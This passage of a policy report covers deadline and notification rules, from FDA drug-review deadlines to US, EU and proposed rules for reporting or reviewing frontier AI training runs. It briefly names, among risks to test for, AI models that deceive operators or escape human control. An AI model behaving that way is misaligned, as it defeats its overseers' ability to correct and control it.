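Most of the research concerns that final approval. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits on reviewing new drug applications, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. It had 6 months to review priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones, cut to 10 after 1997. The target was to review 90% of applications on time. The FDA is not legally required to meet this target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing it could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

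Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data. It first examined whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. It used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved.

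For priority drugs under the 6-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4, and by month 8 it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at month 12, then moved to month 10 when the deadline moved to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at any other time. They used 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 1 in 100 of the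 other drugs were withdrawn, that would imply about 6.5 in 100 of the near-deadline ones. Based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, they suspected that deadlines most affected the last stages of review, when officials settle the warnings and the plans for managing risk.

The FDA disputed the 2008 results at once, saying it could not replicate the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the comparison group are unusual. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety* and reported clear errors in its data and obvious confounding variables that it had left out. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was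 neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. Safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a handful of drugs can greatly change a ratio like 6.92.

Among 222 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent for those approved near the deadline, after adjustment. They were less than half as frequent for drugs reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone evidently isn't the problem. Easy cases may finish early while hard ones stay open until the deadline, and hard cases might lead to more safety events under any timetable.

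*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this difficulty by examining when drugs are approved. Around the world, approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges have significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. The date itself does not make a drug riskier, so this pattern points more directly to hurried reviewers, although officials may still choose which applications to push through first.

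The bunching before deadlines is well established. The harm to safety seems likely, but its size is too uncertain to base a policy on any one of these ratios.

### What a short window needs

A deadline protects applicants from an agency that would otherwise take as long as it liked, as chemical companies have learned since 2016. It also pushes reviewers towards whichever decision has the fewest drawbacks for them on the last day. For drug approvals, fees depended on finishing on time, but Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation than a bad approval. A rushed reviewer may object just to gain time if objecting is easy, but if an objection requires a finding that the reviewer can't yet support, the deadline passes without one.

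A short window also makes the first filing more important, as with merger forms. A 30-day rule for frontier AI models that required developers to submit only the test results they already had would repeat the mistake of the 1976 chemicals law, since a developer that had tested less would have less to disclose. Drafters could avoid this by listing the capability evaluations a developer must complete before the 30 days begin, and by letting the government object when the results are too limited to judge.

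## Reports on training runs under the 2023 US executive order

In May 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both called for government licences, a form of approval rule. The executive order that President Biden signed that October kept the reporting part of this proposal but did not require developers to get permission. It was the first US rule that made AI developers report on models they had not finished training.

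### From licences to reports

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication. He also wanted developers to have models tested before release, both internally and by outsiders, and to publish the results. Licensing is much stricter than registration, because a company can register just by telling the government what it is doing but needs the government's approval to get a licence. Senators from both parties were open to licensing. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a new federal AI agency. Others thought this was premature, a view that Understanding AI published as *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

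A week after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed licensing in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It suggested that licence conditions could include "advance notification of large training runs", risk assessments for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and extensive tests before release. Microsoft also wanted the government to license AI data centres. Their operators would check who their customers were, as banks do, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. A regulator could then compare these reports with developers' notifications and identify any developer that had not given notice. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this plan because it already owned data centres that could probably qualify, though developers could have built licensed data centres of their own.

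The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks. Anderljung and colleagues treated reporting and licensing as separate tools. They argued that regulators could begin collecting information immediately, because regulators need to understand an industry before writing sensible rules for it. They listed voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to get that information. They also advised governments to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few people, since a leak would help adversaries.

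Licences, by contrast, were for activities with evidence of potential large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. If licences did become necessary, they doubted that requiring one only for release would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff may use it internally for months. A company might also never release the model and sell only the inventions the model produces. All three are reasons to tell the government about a model early, whether or not officials can block it.

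The White House required the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but a general licensing system would have needed a new Act of Congress.

### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duty is in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control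 through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from these abilities.

Companies had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- planned and ongoing training, including how the company protected the process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

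The third item was the weakest. Like the 1976 chemicals law, Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not itself require anyone to run a test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the government, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

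The order told Commerce to define technical thresholds for these duties and supplied temporary ones in the meantime.

| What triggered a report | Who had to report | What they had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | The three kinds of information above |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations | The developer | The same |
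| A computing cluster in one data centre, with fast internal networking and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed it | Its existence, location and total computing power |
| A foreign customer's training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of that size | The US cloud provider | The customer's identity and the existence of the run |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute was the only test for a general-purpose model while these thresholds applied. A developer's duty to report therefore did not depend on whether the model was dangerous. The drafting was also slightly awkward, because the temporary threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, yet the duty extended to planned training. The sensible reading is that a developer had to report a plan if the finished model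 would exceed the threshold.

The cloud duty was meant to identify foreign groups that rented American computing power. The order only required the Commerce Department to propose regulations, so the duty did not bind anyone immediately. The department proposed them in January 2024. Under the proposed rules, cloud providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that failed to report such customers.

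Section 4.2 set no waiting period and gave officials no power to object. It also didn't specify how far in advance a company had to report a training run, so a company could have reported a planned run and started it the same day.

### How long it takes to reach the threshold

The 10²⁶ figure is the total number of operations in a training run. Some press reports gave it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI training chip when Biden signed the order. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of their peak speed, because they spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other.

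20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The developer therefore crosses the threshold after nearly five months. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the 20,000 chips would reach it in about three and a half hours. A group with only 200 chips would need two weeks, so a well-funded university laboratory could reach it too.

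The developer in the example would have to report its model but not its cluster, because it would take about 100,000 of these chips to reach the cluster threshold, a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. If a foreign customer rented the same 20,000 chips for the same 145 days, the cloud provider would have nothing to report, because the temporary criteria required both a large run and a large cluster. A customer could therefore have avoided being reported by using fewer chips for longer.

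A developer can do this arithmetic months in advance, which helps it either comply with the duty or avoid it. In the example, stopping the run two days early would keep it under the threshold and make almost no difference to the model.

### Compute as a trigger

According to *Legal Considerations*, compute can be predicted before training begins, tracks a model's performance more closely than the number of parameters or the amount of training data does, and is harder to manipulate. Microsoft called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last, but suggested starting with it and moving to a threshold based on capabilities as soon as possible.

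The White House aimed the reporting duty at the next generation of models by setting the threshold, 10²⁶ operations, above what had been used to train existing ones. A January 2024 news report carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review cited congressional researchers who thought this was slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

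But some of the next generation of models improved without a large increase in training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat this as the main reason to doubt compute thresholds. A model like o1 does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, which depends on the computing power available when someone uses it. A training threshold doesn't count that computing power. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had warned in January 2024 that a model could be dangerous without crossing the threshold.

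Ball and Ramakrishnan also found that training compute is becoming harder to define. When governments first proposed these thresholds, developers spent about 99% of training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. By mid-2025, observers thought that later stages of training took 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. Regulators have to decide whether to count those stages, and how to treat work repeated after a crash, failed experiments, and models that keep learning after release.

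Whether a developer has to report a training run can depend on whether the definition counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which one AI model produces to train another. If a developer spends 9×10²⁵ operations on the run itself and 2×10²⁵ on generating data for it, the run exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold only if both are counted. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the interpretation that exempts it, and officials might have to audit its training records to check.

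If better algorithms let the developer in the worked example train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the run would take about two weeks and fall far below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because computing power gets cheaper and more companies can afford to cross it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that officials with little technical expertise would then spend their time on models that are no longer at the frontier.

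Few developers publish their training compute, so estimates of which models pass 10²⁶ operations are rough. Epoch AI, a research institute, used public information to estimate that Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, took between 4×10²⁶ and 5×10²⁶ operations to train. It also judged that OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was more capable. Outsiders can only guess at the training compute of most leading models of 2026.

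Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large AI companies, for instance those whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. The rules would then cover a company however it trained its models, even if it made them smaller. Anthropic's proposal, described earlier, combines the two approaches by covering only companies that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue or spending threshold. A notice-and-wait rule would also need a specific event to trigger the waiting period, which annual spending does not provide.

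A compute threshold was probably good enough for a rule that only required reports. If it caught a harmless model, the developer lost some staff time. The same mistake would do far more harm under a rule that delayed the model's release by 30 days.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, but Section 4.2 relied on a less familiar provision. This lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had already used this power to survey other industries. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime,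 but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, whereas a company that breaks the merger rules can owe five times that fine for every day of the violation.

Commerce explained why it wanted the reports in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software use AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models and whether to encourage more companies to do so. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for defence work and secure against attack. Commerce also wanted to learn about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models.

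Critics, including business groups and Republican politicians, objected that the administration was using a law about supplies to supervise commercial software. Asking companies for their safety tests every quarter, with no end date and whether or not they sell to the military, looks much more like regulation than a normal industrial survey, such as a count of the companies that can build a product. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who signed the proposed rule, told MeriTalk that the department was building a system "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". That is a good reason to collect the reports, but it sounds more like a warning system than a study of military suppliers.

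The administration's best reply was that the Act lets the President demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and that it defines national defence to include homeland security. The power to demand information doesn't depend on a declared emergency or a defence contract.

No court ruled on the dispute while the order was in force, but judges had become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of an old law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Under another recent doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations* names both developments as obstacles for agencies that want to write or update definitions of frontier models.

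The reporting duty might well have survived a lawsuit, since the provision is broadly worded and the duty only required a few large companies to answer questions. A compulsory waiting period would have been much harder to defend under the same provision. The text lets the President obtain information, but nothing in it suggests that he may delay a product while he reviews that information.

The duty on cloud providers rested on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency (Dorsey & Whitney, 2024). The White House used an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks, first declared in 2015. Mondaq (2023) expected the reports under the order to also help Commerce refine its export controls, a use beyond checking safety.

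### The survey and the proposed quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey. The same day, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety data "so we can review it". She didn't say what the government might do after reviewing the data.

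Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought it reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were doing, given how much the companies were spending and what their chief executives said about the dangers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the reports an important step but wanted much more. Others doubted that the government could make good use of the reports. Some people working with NIST said it lacked the money or expertise to prepare adequate testing standards by its July deadline.

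The January survey was a single request. On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposed rule to make the reports routine, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large computing cluster. The notice would cover current activities and plans for the next six months.

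The bureau would then send questions on training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and 7 days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that no longer had any reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing. These deadlines applied only to paperwork, so a developer, unlike companies in a merger, could train and even release its model before answering any questions.

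The six-month look-ahead would have given officials early warning of most large projects, which companies plan well in advance. It would have worked less well for late decisions. A company with nothing to report on 15 April might decide on 1 May to start a training run on 20 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. With the 20,000 chips from the earlier example, the run would continue until 12 October, so the bureau would learn of it during training. With 100,000 chips, the run would finish on 18 June, almost four weeks before the notice was due. The bureau would send questions after receiving the notice, and the company would have another 30 days to answer them, by which time it could already have released the model.

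The proposal settled some questions about how to measure compute. It counted later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining. It also treated a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. It dropped the requirement that all the machines in a cluster be in one data centre but raised the minimum speed of the connections between them. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data.

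The reports would have taken little staff time. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of work for one employee.

The estimate of "between zero and 15" is strange, because Commerce had sent its compulsory survey more than seven months earlier. The department may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers. It also said the threshold still exceeded the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use, so many of the answers may have concerned plans or clusters instead of finished models.

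Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Security was another difficulty. The bureau described the information as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A foreign spy who obtained the answers would have learned which companies were training the most powerful models and how they protected the weights. The Act requires the government to keep such information confidential, but this does not protect it from hackers.

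### Revocation and what became of the reports

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued and before Commerce had finalized the rule. The quarterly reports never began, and in February 2026 an online tracker of federal rules still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal.

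Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports, but the Defense Production Act provision behind it did not depend on Biden's order. A later President could use the provision to send another survey without a new law from Congress, though critics could raise the same legal objections. Because the next President could easily cancel a duty created by executive order, companies had good reason not to spend much on preparing for quarterly reports.

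The public knows very little about what companies reported. The Act forbids the government to publish confidential answers unless the President decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. Commerce confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not publish a list of the companies that answered, the training runs they described or the test results they supplied. There is also no public record of an official decision that relied on a report. Government testers examined some unreleased models in late 2024, but they got access through voluntary agreements with the developers.

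This secrecy makes it impossible to say whether the duty achieved much. Officials may have learned about important models months before the public did and used the time to prepare, or they may have done nothing with the answers. The Commerce Department published nothing like the annual merger statistics. With so few AI developers, even a simple count might reveal confidential details, but the department could have published a general account of how it used the information.

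If a company's answers had shown that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Commerce could have asked more questions, warned other agencies or tried to persuade the company to wait. Officials would have needed some other law to stop the release, and the company could have released the model while they looked for one.

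## Bills and proposals of 2024 and 2025 for review before release

In April 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. Their plan included the power to stop a release, which the order lacked. The Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* presented the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced it as a bill.

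### A review office in the Commerce Department

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. Eight other agencies, including the NSA, would each have lent it at least one employee.

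A covered model had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, be either general-purpose or designed for work on subjects such as biology or cyber capabilities, and be accessible to users in the United States. Because no user can access a model before its release, the sensible reading of the last condition is that it included any model a developer planned to offer to Americans. "Deploy" meant giving access to anyone outside the company, including by publishing the weights, so internal use needed no notice.

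S. 5616 kept much of the 2023 reporting system. It would have required owners of large data centres to report the centres' locations, and cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to check their foreign customers. Because a new Act of Congress would have imposed these duties, the bill would have avoided the dispute over the Defense Production Act.

The office would also have had a year to design a test of whether a model raised any of the five risks above a baseline. The developer would have run the test itself and submitted the results with a written notice before release. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Hassan, called this a "take-home test". Officials would have graded the results against standard rubrics and could have demanded any further material they thought necessary.

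The bill defined the baseline as what a person could do without access to any covered model. Suppose a covered model already on the market gives amateurs some help in making a toxin, and a competitor wants to release another that gives the same help. The second model would look as dangerous as the first against that baseline, even though releasing it might add very little danger.

After receiving a notice, the Under Secretary in charge of the office could choose whether to open a review. The office could therefore have allowed routine models without a review and concentrated on the worrying ones, as the merger agencies do. Section 5(d) gave it 90 days from the day it accepted the notice to complete a review, and five more days to tell the developer the result.

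To prohibit a release, the Under Secretary had to determine that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the five kinds, and had to explain the decision. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit on each. A developer that lost both reviews and the appeal could have waited about 280 days for a final answer. The bill did not provide for an appeal to a court, though general administrative law would probably have allowed one.

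Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison. Breaking any part of the Act could also bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, nearly 19 times the 2026 maximum daily fine for breaking the merger rules.

### If the office missed its deadline

S. 5616 had no clause on a missed deadline. It banned the release only of models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, so a developer could release its model if the 90 days ran out without a decision. The bill's text therefore had the effect of the "presumption of approval" that the sponsors promised in their summary, although it doesn't contain those words. The sponsors also compared the process with that of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in US companies for security risks.

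The bill did not expressly require developers to wait, either. If the office had accepted a notice on 1 March, its review would have been due by 29 May, and the developer could have learned of a prohibition as late as 3 June. But the developer could have released the model on 2 March without breaking any express provision, as long as it had run the test and sent in the results.

The bill let Commerce set timelines by regulation, so Commerce could have closed this gap. It probably would have, since a "pre-deployment" review makes little sense otherwise. But the sponsors left the main feature of a notice-and-wait rule to regulations that a later administration could have weakened.

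It is also unclear whether the office could have objected late. It had five days after finishing its review, whenever that was, to announce a prohibition, and no clause ended its power to prohibit after day 90. Courts often let an agency act after a missed deadline if the law sets no consequence for missing it. A developer could therefore have released a model on day 91 and received a prohibition on day 120. Such a late prohibition might have worked as a recall, but only for a hosted model.

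### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licences in a framework they published in September 2023. Two years later they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which leaves the question of licensing for later. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, which oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and other details.

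Nobody could release a covered system without complying with these two duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum under S. 5616.

The tests would cover more than the five risks in S. 5616. They would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an adversary build weapons. The list of harms also includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, though it is hard to see how testing a single model could measure that.

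S. 2938 sets no waiting period, so it has no default at expiry. The Energy Department would send the developer a report on the risks it found, but it would neither approve nor refuse a release. Even if the tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a developer that had met both duties could release it the next day. The developer could also go ahead if the department made no requests and sent no response. The bill is closest to a notification-only duty, with a very large penalty for refusing to answer.

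S. 2938 could still cause long delays, because it doesn't define "participate in the program". The department might decide that a developer had not participated until the tests were finished, or it might keep requesting information. A merger agency can extend its review only once on its own authority, but the bill sets no such limit and gives the department no deadline. Repeated requests would therefore be much more likely to delay a developer than silence from the department.

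Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary, called the arrangement in S. 2938 "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding, which makes slow testing more likely. S. 5616 would have required its office to write procedures for protecting companies' sensitive information. S. 2938 has no such requirement, even though the department could demand model weights.

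Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the programme to produce evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also develop options, possibly including nationalization, for responding if AI that exceeded human abilities in most fields seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

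### The case for requiring approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an approval rule, would go further than either bill. Developers would need permission both to train and to release any model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The plan bases its procedure mainly on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it.

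*Certified Safe* argues that developers know far more about their models than officials do. When a company can't sell its product until it has demonstrated safety, it has a strong reason to share what it knows and to invent better tests. The regulator's caseload should be small because few companies can afford to train frontier models. The paper also argues that these models, like aircraft, already go through separate stages of design, production and testing, so a regulator could check each stage without forcing companies to reorganize their work.

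It adds that a regulator able to recall products is an approval regulator "in all but name". That overstates the similarity, because a regulator must act to recall a product but can block one that needs approval by doing nothing.

Under the plan, a developer would first tell a hypothetical Federal AI Administration how much compute it intended to use. If that amount exceeded a threshold, the developer would apply for permission to train, describing the model, training schedule, safety measures and data centre security. It would also predict the model's capabilities at several points during training.

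The developer would then save copies of the unfinished model at those points and test them against its predictions, which would help show whether the developer understood what it was building. If a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further, the regulator could order a pause.

During training, the developer and the regulator would also agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run most of the experiments. Officials could watch some and repeat a sample, without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a document setting out the conditions for its use.

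| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | Time limit on the government | If the government says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Run the official test and send the results with a notice | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | The developer may release |
| S. 2938 | Take part in the programme and hand over what the department requests | None | The developer may release if it has complied |
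| *Certified Safe* | Get permission to train, then permission to release | A schedule negotiated for each model | The developer must keep waiting |

*Certified Safe* relies heavily on the FAA's safety record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft but left much of the certification work to Boeing. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

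It also concedes that aviation has much clearer requirements than AI. The FAA can demand that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after a landing, and an engineer can check this with a clock and a light meter. No comparable list of requirements exists for AI models, and many of the experiments needed to check one don't exist either. A very precise list might also omit an important danger and still make everyone think the model was safe.

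On this point *Certified Safe* cites Daniel Carpenter, one of the researchers who studied drug approval deadlines, and Carson Ezell. Their 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, examines the plausibility and pitfalls of a drug-style regulator for AI. *Certified Safe* draws from it the point that AI poses new kinds of risk, so regulators can't easily tell whether their list of requirements is complete.

Enforcement would be hard too. A developer could falsify its results, release a different model from the one officials approved, or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. *Certified Safe* suggests inspections, repeated experiments and protection for whistleblowers, but says the problem persists despite much research.

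### Objections and replies

One objection to all these plans was that they would protect the companies already in the lead. OpenAI and Microsoft had both asked for licensing, and both could afford large compliance departments. Because of this concern, the sponsors of S. 5616 included a statement that new rules should not bar new entrants.

Supporters could reply that start-ups would rarely reach 10²⁶ operations. *Certified Safe* reports that the most capable models of 2024 already cost over $100 million to train and that none had reached that threshold. It also mentions subsidies for smaller companies. California legislators added a cost condition to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, so that cheaper computing would not bring more companies over the threshold. Under that condition, a model's training compute had to have cost at least $100 million.

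Neither reply addresses the cost of waiting. A large company can rely on income from its other products during a 90-day review, but a start-up whose only product is under review may run out of money.

The lack of agreed tests was a stronger objection, because a regulator without a good test must either approve models it doesn't understand or refuse them on suspicion. S. 5616 gave an office that did not yet exist one year to design the test. S. 2938 takes the better approach of starting testing first and letting Congress decide afterwards whether officials should be able to block a release. However, a dangerous model could reach the public in the meantime. *Certified Safe* recommends that agencies and companies start improving their tests immediately, since an approval system would depend on them.

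Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to making models the target of regulation at all. They pointed out that drug laws apply to individual products, which works because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They thought AI was more like banking, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight. Reviewing one model at a time could also miss the danger that two fairly safe models might pose together, for instance if one can act independently and the other has unusual knowledge of biological weapons.

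They also asked what counts as a new model when developers keep combining existing ones and connecting them to other software. Requiring a filing for every small change would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss an important change. Under their company-based alternative, any developer spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report separately on any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a serious risk.

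This separate report could trigger a waiting period, but someone would then have to define a "major decision", and companies would argue over that much as they would over a "new model". The proposal mostly removes the difficulty for routine reporting, where an unclear boundary does little harm, but it helps less with a rule that delays releases.

Ball and Ramakrishnan considered the objection that a company might split its research among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They replied that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a manoeuvre would be obvious among so few developers. Another objection was that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they conceded that they had no very good solution for the risks those companies would pose. They took no position on how strict the rules should be,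 and their approach could support anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

Neither bill became law. The sponsors of S. 5616 introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, mainly as a starting point for the next one. AGORA's entry on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed S. 2938 as a proposal in February 2026. Legislators in California and New York turned instead to rules that require developers to publish their safety plans. These rules do not delay releases or require an agreed test of danger. The House draft of June 2026 takes a similar approach. It would require large developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

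## Notification duties in force in the European Union, US states and China

While these bills stalled in Congress, notification duties for developers of frontier models took effect elsewhere. In the European Union, a developer may have to send a notice before training starts, and California requires a public report by the day of release. Neither duty requires the developer to wait for an official's answer. China calls its procedure a filing, but a company there can't lawfully open a chatbot to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing.

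### The European notice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 US figure. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

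The second trigger can bring the notice forward by months. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they would pass 10²⁵ after about 14 days. If the two weeks ran only from that point, the notice could arrive four weeks into training, when a run the size of GPT-4's would be finishing. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, and *Recital 112*, the Act's explanatory passage on this procedure, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives that planning as the reason for early notice. A developer that commits on 1 March to a large run starting on 1 June should notify the Commission by 15 March.

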